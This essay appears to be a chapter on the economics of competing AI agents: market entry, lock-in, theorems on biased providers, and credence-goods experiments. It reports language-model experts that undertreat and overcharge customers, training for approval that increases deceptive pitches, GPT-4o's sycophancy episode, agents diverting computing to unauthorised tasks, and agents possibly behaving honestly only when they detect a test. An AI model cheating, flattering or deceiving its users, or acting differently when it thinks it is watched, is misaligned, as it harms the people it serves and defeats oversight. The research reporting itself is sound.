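Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues call the supply of AI agents virtually unconstrained and expect them to have less pricing power than human agents, who can charge a lot when the best are scarce. This is a good reason to expect low monopoly rents for any skill that several providers can supply.

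The copies still need computers to run on, so the owners of scarce chips can earn a rent even if the software has many substitutes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports an estimate that demand for tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Copying an agent does not make its conduct easier to observe. A thousand copies of the purchasing agent would each have the same cost of searching and the same chance of hitting the target without searching, so the necessary bonus would remain 33.3. Software does not get tired, but the quality of an agent's work may depend on how much computing it uses, as Shahidi and colleagues note. A provider that charges a flat fee per purchase keeps whatever it does not spend on the search, while one that charges by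 the token has the opposite incentive and might let the agent run longer than the task requires. The customer cannot easily check either provider's conduct.

Something like this can happen even when many companies sell the same model. Developers of open-weight models publish the numerical weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and sell access to it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found more than 20 companies hosting some of these models. They note that a host could serve a slightly different version, for example by storing the weights less precisely or limiting how much text the model can take in, but they do not show how often hosts do this. If a host did it to offer a lower price, its bid would resemble the offer to work for a bonus of 20.

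### Entry and prices in the market for AI models

Demirer and colleagues took much of their data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. During 2025, the number of models that had appeared there rose from about 250 to about 650, and the number of organisations creating them roughly doubled to 85. The number of hosts rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. Most of the newcomers worked with open-weight models. The number of organisations creating closed models, whose weights are private, stayed at ten from April onwards.

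Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (journal version, 2026) that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar scores. Both facts suggest strong competition, although cheaper computing and better software would also have lowered prices. These figures measure the price of access, so they are weak evidence of how faithfully the models serve their users.

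The prices of individual closed models rarely change. A working paper by Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by usage, hosts changed the price of open-weight models in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Creators of closed models usually keep the launch price and later release a better model at about the same price. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open source, describes open models in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* as an emerging competitive floor that restrains prices. That floor seems to be some way below the price most buyers were paying in 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost six times as much on average and still handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter.

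Buyers may have paid more for good reasons, such as better performance on tasks that the benchmarks miss. But the same pattern appears among hosts of a single open-weight model, where quality should differ much less. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cuts its price by 10% gains about 11% more usage. If every buyer chose the cheapest copy, a small cut would win almost the whole market. Speed and reliability explain some of the difference, and doubt about what a cheap host is really serving may also contribute.

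The balance between open and closed models has since changed. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz reports a later OpenRouter snapshot in which open-weight models had 69% of usage. This is a single reading from a blog and does not show whether existing customers switched or new ones arrived, but it is a reason not to treat the 2025 shares as permanent.

Open-weight models have also stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed by four months on average since January on its combined index of model ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A model a few months behind the best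 is probably good enough to buy boxes for the maker of kitchen scales, so the company has a real alternative to any closed provider. A firm whose competitors all use the newest models may feel that it has much less choice.

### Who actually switches

Developers do move to better models, and the leading models change quickly. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

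Much of this movement may be between models from the same provider. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while other providers' models lost very little. But some customers did change providers. In programming, Anthropic's models led until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August.

The number of real alternatives also depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that usage in many categories of work, including programming and health, was about as concentrated as a market with two or three equal-sized firms. A buyer choosing among 650 models may find only a few that others in the same line of work use.

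A firm that uses several models at once can compare them, but few firms divide their work much. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent more than 90% of their usage to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues read as experimentation. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in that period, so many of the firms with two models were probably comparing two products from one provider. A trial can show that another model is better or cheaper, but it is much less useful for detecting whether the main agent is putting in less effort months later. To detect that, the firm would need to keep giving similar work to both.

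OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it is elsewhere. Its customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies, and they can replace one model with another without rebuilding their connection to the marketplace. The maker of kitchen scales uses an agent, which combines a model with records, permissions and links to other software. Very little of the market data covers switching between agents.

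### Lock-in through memory and integration

After a year at a firm, a purchasing agent has learned which suppliers deliver late and how much damage to a box the firm will tolerate, and it has access to the accounts and the stock system. Without this knowledge and access, a rival may do worse for several months even if it runs on a better model. The incumbent agent's provider can then let quality slip, or raise the price, by roughly as much as it would cost the firm to rebuild that knowledge elsewhere.

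Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent that differ in how easily the user can leave. A "bring-your-own" agent belongs to the user's side and carries their instructions and preferences from one marketplace to another. A "bowling-shoe" agent is supplied by the marketplace, much as a bowling alley lends shoes. It is easy to start using and has access to the marketplace's data and tools, but it is harder to take elsewhere and may favour the marketplace's interests.

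A firm with its own agent may still not have a free choice. Marketplaces can slow down outside agents or withhold data from them, and Shahidi and colleagues think marketplaces might eventually allow access only through their own agents. The firm could then have to use the marketplace's agent to reach a particular supplier, even with dozens of other purchasing agents to choose from. It can partly protect itself by keeping its supplier records in its own files, in a format any agent can read. But it would still have to give a new agent time to prove itself, and the marketplace's agent may have learned things about the firm's orders that only the marketplace can see.

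## Competition among providers that are misaligned in different ways

If every provider builds purchasing agents that favour the provider's own business, even a firm that can easily switch agents may only exchange one bias for another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a user facing several competing, biased providers still does about as well as she would with one perfectly faithful provider. The main condition is that the biases differ enough to offset one another, which makes precise the premise that the agents' faults differ.

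### Providers commit, then the user responds

The model has one user, who is the principal, and several providers. The user has to choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe, and the best choice depends on facts she does not know. The providers' AI models have information about those facts, but each provider has its own preferences about what the user does. The game runs in four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will reply to anything the user might say, given what the model knows. In practice, this means training a model and releasing it.
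2. The user learns all the rules, then decides how to question the models and how to act on their answers.
3. A particular case comes up. The user talks to the models and chooses an action.
4. The user and the providers each receive a payoff that depends only on the action and the facts.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game because some players commit first and others respond. It extends Bayesian persuasion, a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which an adviser chooses in advance what to reveal.

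The providers' rules form a Nash equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. There may be several equilibria, and a good one often exists whatever the providers want. For example, if two providers both reveal everything, neither can keep the user uninformed by withholding information. Bad equilibria could also exist, but Collina and colleagues' theorems rule them out.

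### The market alignment condition

The theorems rest on the market alignment condition, which requires that some weighted mix of the providers' goals come close to the user's own goal:

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*, for every action *a* and every state *y*

- *y* is the state of the world, meaning the facts that the user does not know.
- *u*(*a*, *y*) is the user's payoff, between 0 and 1, if she takes action *a* in state *y*.
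- *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are the payoffs of the *k* providers, on the same scale.
- *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1.
- *c* is a constant, the same for every action and state.
- *ε* is the largest error that remains anywhere.

The goals that such weights can produce form the convex hull of the providers' goals. If we draw three providers' goals as points on paper, their convex hull is the filled triangle with those points as its corners. The user's goal has to lie in or near the triangle, apart from the shift by *c*, but it can be far from every corner. Adding a provider can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as suitable ones exist.

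Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies with one drug each, and the doctor prescribes exactly one drug. Each provider shares the doctor's utility *u*, which reflects her concern for the patient, but also gets a bonus *b* when she prescribes its own company's drug. If she prescribes drug 1, provider 1 gets *u* + *b* and provider 2 gets *u*. If she prescribes drug 2, the payoffs are reversed. The average is *u* + *b*/2 in both cases, which is the doctor's utility plus a constant, so the condition holds exactly (*ε* = 0), however large the bonus. If one bonus is bigger than the other, the condition still holds exactly for a weighted average that gives less weight to the provider with the bigger bonus.

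Now suppose both providers favour drug 1, perhaps because the same company sponsors them. Every mix of their goals then gives *u* + *b* for drug 1 and *u* for drug 2. At best, the constant offsets half of *b*, which leaves an error of *b*/2 for each drug.

The condition can also fail less obviously. If the doctor has the option of prescribing nothing, both providers prefer a prescription to none, and the smallest possible error is *b*/4. The maker of kitchen scales would have the same problem if its purchasing services earned commission. The services' preferences for different suppliers might cancel out, but their shared preference for larger orders would not.

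### Why some provider prefers honesty

Suppose the doctor has 100 patients, of whom 50 need drug 1 and 50 need drug 2. Each correct prescription is worth 1 to the doctor and to both providers, and each provider gets a bonus of 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug. Provider 1's model recommends drug 1 for the 50 patients who need it and for 20 who need drug 2, and it recommends drug 2 for the other 30. Provider 2's model gives no information. The doctor follows provider 1's advice because it is right more often than not, and 80 patients get the correct drug.

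| | Doctor | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 misleads the doctor | 80 | 80 + 140 = 220 | 80 + 60 = 140 |
| Either provider is fully honest | 100 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

Provider 2 gains 60 by switching to an honest rule, so the misleading arrangement is not an equilibrium. The providers' average payoff rises from 180 to 200, the same increase as the doctor's. The proof generalizes this example. Whenever the user does worse than she would with a faithful provider, the providers also do worse on average, and at least one of them would gain by becoming faithful.

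If both providers favoured drug 1, each would get 220 from misleading the doctor and 200 from honesty, so neither would switch.

When the condition holds only approximately, the user can lose up to 2*ε*, because the proof compares two outcomes and the error *ε* counts once for each. When both providers favour drug 1, 2*ε* equals the bonus of 2 per patient. The doctor can lose at most 1 per patient, so the guarantee gives no protection.

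### Three guarantees

The first theorem assumes that the user consults all the models and that one faithful model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the model know. The second assumption holds, for example, if a model can pass on all its information. Under these assumptions, it makes no difference which provider turns honest, and in every equilibrium the user gets within 2*ε* of what a faithful provider would give her.

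The second theorem allows a faithful model to give only approximate values for each action, but it requires the user to behave predictably. In every round she reports her honest estimate of each action's value, and at the end she usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best (economists call this quantal response). The theorem also assumes that the user's information and the model's are substitutes, meaning roughly that hers adds less once she knows the model's.

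This guarantee subtracts an estimation error and a choice error as well as 2*ε*. The estimation error shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions, the paper's formula requires more than 100 billion billion rounds to keep these two errors to a total of 0.3. The formula covers the worst case, and real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

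The third theorem is the most relevant to a firm buying AI services. It covers a user who evaluates every provider's model and then deals only with the provider that serves her best. In every equilibrium she again gets within 2*ε of what a faithful provider would give her, with no further assumption about who knows what. If she were getting less, any provider could win her over by offering the faithful rule. Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022, but they relied on an assumption that Collina and colleagues do not need, that each adviser had some chance of being perfectly aligned with the user.

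In this version, providers care what the user does even if she picks someone else, and they get nothing for being picked. That describes a drug company fairly well. A provider that earns its money from subscriptions may care a lot about being picked and very little about which boxes its customer buys.

### Several advisers without competition

Collina and colleagues show that a user who asks several biased models and combines their answers can fail to get the same benefit, even when the market alignment condition holds exactly.

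In their example, a judge believes there is a 2/3 probability that a defendant is guilty. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant, 1 for convicting an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence attorney gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant, 1 for acquitting a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The two advisers' payoffs add up to the judge's in every case.

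Suppose each adviser plans as if the judge had no other source of information. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence attorney calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent, which is just truthful enough for the judge to acquit them. The judge's expected payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would get the same 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either adviser, so the two together don't improve her expected payoff.

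Competition gives the prosecutor a reason to expose the guilty defendants the defence attorney hides. Revealing the truth raises the prosecutor's expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3, but the prosecutor has to notice what the defence attorney is doing.

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) measured how little a single biased adviser may help a user. The user guesses the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, and the adviser wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the adviser does what is best for itself, she gets at most one and a half times as many answers right as she would without advice. If the answers are statistically independent, she gets no more right than she would without advice.

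### Do real models meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of models come closer to a user's goals than the best single model. One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, told to judge like an ordinary person, stood in for the user. The same model, given 100 reworded versions of those instructions, stood in for the providers. Another test used film ratings from MovieLens, with each film's average rating as the user's goal.

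With all 100 versions available, the best weighted mix had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single version on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. Because these errors are squared, the typical error was about 30% lower on ETHICS and 46% lower on MovieLens. The results were similar when the versions took on different characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films.

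A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. The researchers sampled 50 respondents from each of four surveys. The best mix of models again matched people better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

These results support the general idea, but they do not show that the condition holds in a real market. The theorems require the error to be small for every action and state, whereas the tests measured average errors. In the first two tests, the "providers" were one model under different instructions, which reveals little about how much competing products differ. Measurements of how similar real models are have been less encouraging. A model's opinions about films or politics also need not match its provider's commercial interests.

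The condition might also hold if providers all try to serve the user and their errors are random, so that the errors average out. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many providers this would take. With ten actions and ten states, a 95% chance of an error no larger than 0.1 would require about 415 independently built models, and the user could still lose 0.2. In 2025, OpenRouter had models from only about a fifth as many organisations. Fewer models might be enough if they were weighted well in the average, but their errors may not be random. In the MovieLens test, the simple average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single version, which suggests that many of them erred in the same direction.

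The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one provider, using three small tables of payoffs and up to six providers. The user always got at least the minimum guaranteed by the theorem, and usually more. In most cases, adding a second provider improved her result substantially. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition did not always help when the condition failed. The simulated providers worked out their best replies by design, so these results illustrate the theory but do not show how real companies would behave.

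### Many users with different goals

Real providers serve many users, who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to this case. The outcome depends on whether a provider can offer each user a different conversation rule or must offer everyone the same one, as it does when it publishes an open-weight model.

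The extended condition requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. A drug company whose payoff is the number of prescriptions meets this requirement, but a provider that cares only about who wins an election doesn't, because the value of one person's vote depends on how everyone else votes. The condition also requires each user's goal to be close to a weighted mix of the parts of the providers' payoffs that concern her.

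With personalised models, every user gets close to what a faithful provider could offer her. If one doctor is getting poor advice, a rival can offer her a better model without changing what any other doctor sees. This guarantee covers only information that all the relevant providers have, so a provider can still hold back something only it knows.

If each provider must offer the same anonymous model to everyone, both may say nothing useful. Suppose two users each need to know which of 11 equally likely states is true. A correct answer is worth 1 to a user, and abstaining is worth 0.1, slightly more than guessing. Both providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 answers correctly and 0.75 if user 2 abstains, and provider 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If both providers stay silent, both users abstain and each provider gets 0.75. If either reveals the answer, both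 users learn it and each provider gets only 0.25. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1. With personalised models, provider 1 would tell user 1, provider 2 would tell user 2, and both users would learn the answer.

Anonymous models can also give good guarantees, but only under the stronger condition that each provider's own goal is close to a weighted mix of its users' goals. In tests on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users, the error was 30–40% larger for this condition than for the weaker one. The loss that the guarantee allows a group also scales with the error times a multiplier, which is larger if no provider gives that group much weight. With people grouped by political ideology and only one model, the multiplier for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Even with a multiplier of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss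 of 0.7. Adding one or two models greatly reduced the multiplier.

In an anonymous market, a single new user with different goals can also destroy the guarantee for existing users, which does not happen with personalised models. This risk is a reason not to expect open-weight models to restrain bias the way they restrain prices.

### How well the assumptions fit

Related research casts more doubt on the assumptions than on the proofs. In this game, the AI models only give advice and the user always chooses the action, whereas the maker of kitchen scales lets its agent place orders. The game also assumes that effort costs providers nothing. Every provider that charges a flat fee would like to spend less on computing, and no weighted mix of the providers' preferences can cancel out one they all share. The theorems therefore cover biased advice but not careless searching.

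Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models something closer to this second problem. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task. Prices provide discipline, because the remaining useful capacity becomes more valuable as agents divert more. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone. This risk weakens the discipline, because the loss would reduce the return to honest production more than it would reduce the agents' reward from diversion. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with relatively little diversion. This is weak evidence, given the source of the estimates.

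Collina and colleagues also take the providers' goals as given, but competition may change how much the providers differ. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Raghavan, who found that competition among generative models tends to make their output more alike, though stronger competition can counteract this. If providers end up seeking the same customers and sources of revenue, their biases may stop offsetting one another.

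Commitment is a reasonable assumption for a model whose weights stay fixed after release. It is less reasonable for an agent that changes as it accumulates memory, as Collina and colleagues acknowledge, or for a service whose provider can rewrite its hidden instructions. Economists call advice without commitment "cheap talk". *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap talk describes language-model advisers better, because they cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

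In one experiment, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the user's guess to be too high by a set amount. If that amount is 0.12, an adviser in a cheap-talk equilibrium can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26. Language models acting as the adviser revealed about 4.5 times as much information. They typically reported the true number plus 0.12, so anyone who knew about the bias could subtract it.

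This is good for users, but it also shows that the models were not playing the equilibrium that the theory predicts. They may be able to play it, because the reasoning models gave a correct strategic answer in 20–99% of their messages after a hint about how many intervals a strategic adviser would use. A provider that trained its model to maximise sales might bring out this ability.

Nash equilibrium is a strong assumption too. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that, in a related game with several advisers, finding even one adviser's best reply is computationally intractable in general. The guarantees for a fully rational user rest on a much weaker assumption, that a provider adopts the faithful rule whenever it would gain by doing so. If providers ignored gains smaller than 0.05, perhaps because retraining is expensive, the guarantees would weaken by only 0.05.

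The theory also assumes that the provider can adopt the faithful rule. It applies to a company that could build a faithful model but prefers not to. Competition cannot supply a faithful model if nobody knows how to build one.

Collusion is a more serious problem, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out changes that one provider would make alone. In the example with 100 patients, misleading the doctor raises provider 1's payoff by only 20 and lowers provider 2's by 60, so no side payment could make both better off. But suppose provider 1's bonus is 5 instead of 2. The market alignment condition still holds exactly, with different weights. Misleading the doctor now raises provider 1's payoff by 80, from 350 to 430, and still lowers provider 2's by 60. If provider 1 gives 70 of that gain to provider 2 in return for staying silent, both are better off, and 20 patients get the wrong drug.

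Finally, the user has to know the providers' rules and draw the right conclusions from the models' answers. Collina and colleagues suggest that she can learn the rules from experience, or from an evaluation period before she signs a contract. That works if she can tell good advice from bad. Otherwise, providers may compete on how convincing their models are. In El and Zou's simulations in *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, training models to win customers raised sales by 6.3% and deception by 14.0%.

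## Competition when the principal cannot judge the work

The case for competition depends on the principal being able to tell a better agent from a worse one. For many services, the principal cannot do this even after the work is finished. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair does not know whether a cheaper one would have been enough. Economists call such services credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Medical treatment, legal advice and software repair are other examples, and people already use language models for all three.

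### Three ways to cheat

Suppose a maker of kitchen scales hires an AI agent to repair its stock software whenever orders stop going through. Half the faults are small and half are large, and the firm cannot tell which kind it has. Working software is worth 10 to the firm. The agent charges 4 for a minor repair, which costs it 2 and fixes only small faults. It charges 8 for a major repair, which costs it 6 and fixes both kinds.

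| Fault | What the agent does | Firm's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Honest work: minor repair, bill for 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Small | Overcharging: minor repair, bill for 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Small | Overtreatment: major repair, bill for 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | Honest work: major repair, bill for 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | Undertreatment: minor repair, bill for 8 | −8 | 6 |

Overcharging moves 4 from the firm to the agent. Overtreatment also costs the firm 4, but the agent gains nothing because it spends the money on unnecessary work. Undertreatment costs the firm 10 and earns the agent only 4. The firm will notice undertreatment, since the software still doesn't work. But it can't distinguish overcharging or overtreatment from an honest major repair, because all three leave it with working software and a bill for 8.

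Now suppose four agents compete for the job and nothing prevents them from cheating. Whichever agent gets the job earns most by doing the minor repair and billing for the major one. A firm that expects this has an even chance of getting working software, so hiring an agent is worth 5 to it before it pays. If managing without a repair is worth 1.6, the highest whole-number price it will pay is 3. Competition lowers the price to 3 and the firm hires one of the agents, but that agent never fixes a large fault.

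### What competition changed for human buyers

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment with 936 students that used these costs and values. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played for 16 rounds. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. In some groups, each buyer faced a single seller chosen at random. In others, buyers could choose among the four sellers after seeing their prices.

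The researchers also varied three other conditions. Under liability, sellers had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers could bill only for that treatment. Under reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before but did not learn how those sellers had treated other buyers.

Without any of these safeguards, competition raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73% and cut the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35. It did not make sellers more honest. They undertreated 73% of large problems with competition and 53% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. With or without competition, buyers would on average have done better by staying out of the market.

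Competition helped buyers much more when sellers were liable:

| Buyer's average profit per round | One seller | Choice of four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| Liability | 2.12 | 4.56 |

Sellers still overcharged about 70% of the time under liability, but competition lowered the average price paid from 7.77 to 5.42. Buyers could compare prices but not quality, which liability addressed.

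Verifiability worked less well than theory predicts. In theory it should work as well as liability, because a seller who charges 3 and 7 earns a margin of 1 on either treatment and has no reason to choose the wrong one. When buyers had only one seller, sellers chose equal margins in only about 4% of cases, and they undertreated 60% of large problems. With verifiability, adding competition raised efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved, from 16% to 34%, compared with 92% under liability and competition.

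Reputation did not reliably reduce undertreatment either, probably in part because buyers with small problems cannot discover that a seller would have cheated them on a large one. Still, even without safeguards or competition, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

### Language models as experts and customers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a similar market with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing all four experts and all four customers. Each condition had 40 single-round markets. Erlei gave some experts no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, maximise the joint payoff or care only about fairness.

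Without liability, no customer hired an expert in any of these markets, even under verifiability. The customers assumed that experts would cheat whenever it paid, and they were often right. Each expert had to state in advance how it would treat every customer, and experts with no objective or a selfish one usually planned to cheat. In Erlei's comparison markets without liability, about two-thirds of human customers hired a human expert.

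With liability, every model customer hired an expert, but the price of the major treatment stayed close to the monopoly level of 8. It was 7 when experts had no objective or a selfish one, and 8 when they had either of the other two objectives. A monopolist could charge at most 8, because a customer who pays 8 for a solved problem gains 2, slightly more than the 1.6 from staying out. The competitive benchmark is 5. Under liability, a selfish expert always bills for the major treatment and has an average cost of 4, so 5 is the lowest whole-number price that leaves a profit.

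The experts had a strong reason to undercut one another. If all four charged 7 and each served one customer, each would expect to earn 3. An expert that cut its price to 6 would attract all four customers and expect to earn 8. However, copies of one model with the same instructions all posted the same prices, so customers had no cheaper expert to choose. Customers entered because the deal was better than staying out, which put no pressure on the price. The market also ended after one round, before any expert could lose customers and learn from it. These explanations do not require the experts to have coordinated.

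Two other results suggest that experience matters, although the evidence is mixed. When Erlei had the model serve human customers under liability, the model charged 8. It charged only 6 after seeing records of 300 simulated markets, but still charged 8 after seeing records of 300 human decisions. Human sellers in single-round markets also chose 8 more often than any other price under liability, but their prices varied, so many customers could find a cheaper seller.

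*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1, and added markets that lasted 16 rounds. In the single-round markets with liability, 50 for each objective, all customers again entered, and experts with no objective or a selfish one charged 8. In the longer markets, agents could see their own past prices and payoffs, and prices fell quickly. Erlei and Meub did not run longer markets with liability, so it is unclear whether repetition would bring the price of 8 down to 5.

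The table compares their longer markets with the human ones. All of these markets had competition, but neither liability nor verifiability.

| Experts and customers | Reputation | Customers who traded | Price paid | Large problems undertreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 73% | 5.35 | 73% |
| People | Yes | 85% | 5.80 | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | No | 77% | 4.66 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | Yes | 88% | 4.63 | 87% |
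| GPT-5.1, selfish experts | No | 67% | 3.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, selfish experts | Yes | 78% | 4.11 | 100% |

Model customers got lower prices than human customers did, but model experts cheated more. The model customers mostly looked at price. Each expert that attracted any customers served about three of the four, compared with one or two in the human markets. An expert could therefore win most of the market with a low price and still leave large problems unsolved.

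Erlei and Meub report that reputation reduced total income when experts were selfish and raised it when experts had no objective, but luck may explain much of the difference in income. If half of all problems are large and experts undertreat every one of them, a market should earn at most 12 per round on average. Without reputation, the selfish experts and their customers earned 15.2, which is possible only if small problems happened to be more common than planned. This imbalance affects the fraud rates less, because they count only large problems.

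The experts' instructions mattered far more than competition. Erlei and Meub told some experts to maximise the joint payoff and others to care about fairness, and both groups undertreated only 2–6% of large problems in these markets. Those maximising the joint payoff set prices so low that they lost money, which a real provider could not do for long. Those told to be fair roughly broke even without reputation and made a profit with it.

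These fraud rates come from a game in which the researchers told the models to act as participants and find a strategy, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial AI agents cheat their users. They better support the conclusion that the choice among rivals did not correct experts inclined to cheat.

Erlei's work also suggests why providers might deploy selfish AI experts. When the customers were human and sellers were liable, groups of four such experts earned 12.4, while groups of human experts earned 5.2. Customers earned a total of 7.6 with AI experts and 10.1 with human experts. Most human experts chose to delegate to the AI when they could.

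### Competing for approval

If principals cannot judge results, agents may compete to make a good impression instead. El and Zou tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In one variant, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

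The readers saw only the messages, so they could not check a claim against the product description or news story. Another model, GPT-4o, did have the originals and looked for misrepresentation and disinformation. The results for text feedback were:

| Task | Model | Share of contests won against untrained version | False or misleading messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
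| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |

The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deception, come from different training methods. The method that raised deception by 14.0% raised the win rate by 5.9 percentage points. That rise in deception is about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, and the untrained model's count varied by more than that when GPT-4o repeated the check. The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, with false posts rising from about 17 to 49. But Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular.

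The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated readers. When they used age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, training still increased misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric, but on average it no longer increased disinformation in the election task.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Few of those pitches were misleading, so most of the gain probably came from better writing. Agents therefore don't always need to deceive to win approval, but a principal who sees only the pitch cannot reject the deceptive ones. El and Zou note that real customers might penalise invented claims if they could check them.

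Flattery is another way to win approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The case shows that training for approval can produce flattery, but not that pressure from rivals caused it. OpenAI acted quickly partly because the flattery was obvious, and users might not notice a milder form.

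Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, sycophantic answers made participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A provider that made its model less sycophantic might therefore lose customers to one that did not.

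### Liability, testing and second opinions

Liability has the strongest experimental support of any remedy, but the experimenters enforced it perfectly by preventing sellers from choosing a treatment that would fail. Dulleck and colleagues point out that real liability requires someone to prove that the work failed, which may be impossible if, for example, the only evidence is a patient's pain. The result may also depend on what the customer did. If the seller cannot be sure of the diagnosis, the threat of a lawsuit encourages overtreatment.

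Liability would work fairly well for the kitchen-scale maker's software repairs, because the firm can see whether orders go through. It would work less well for advice on which software to buy. The provider, not the agent, would have to bear the liability. The firm would still need competition to keep the price down, as the high prices in the single-round markets show.

Independent testing could make competition more effective by helping principals judge the quality of what they buy. Dulleck and colleagues compare their results with experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues, in which competition and reputation both had large benefits. Every buyer in those experiments needed high quality, so buyers always discovered when a seller had cheated. A tester could create similar conditions by giving repair agents software with known faults and publishing which repairs they made and what they charged.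 This works only if agents treat real customers as they treat the tester, and an agent that can recognise a test may be honest only while it is being tested.

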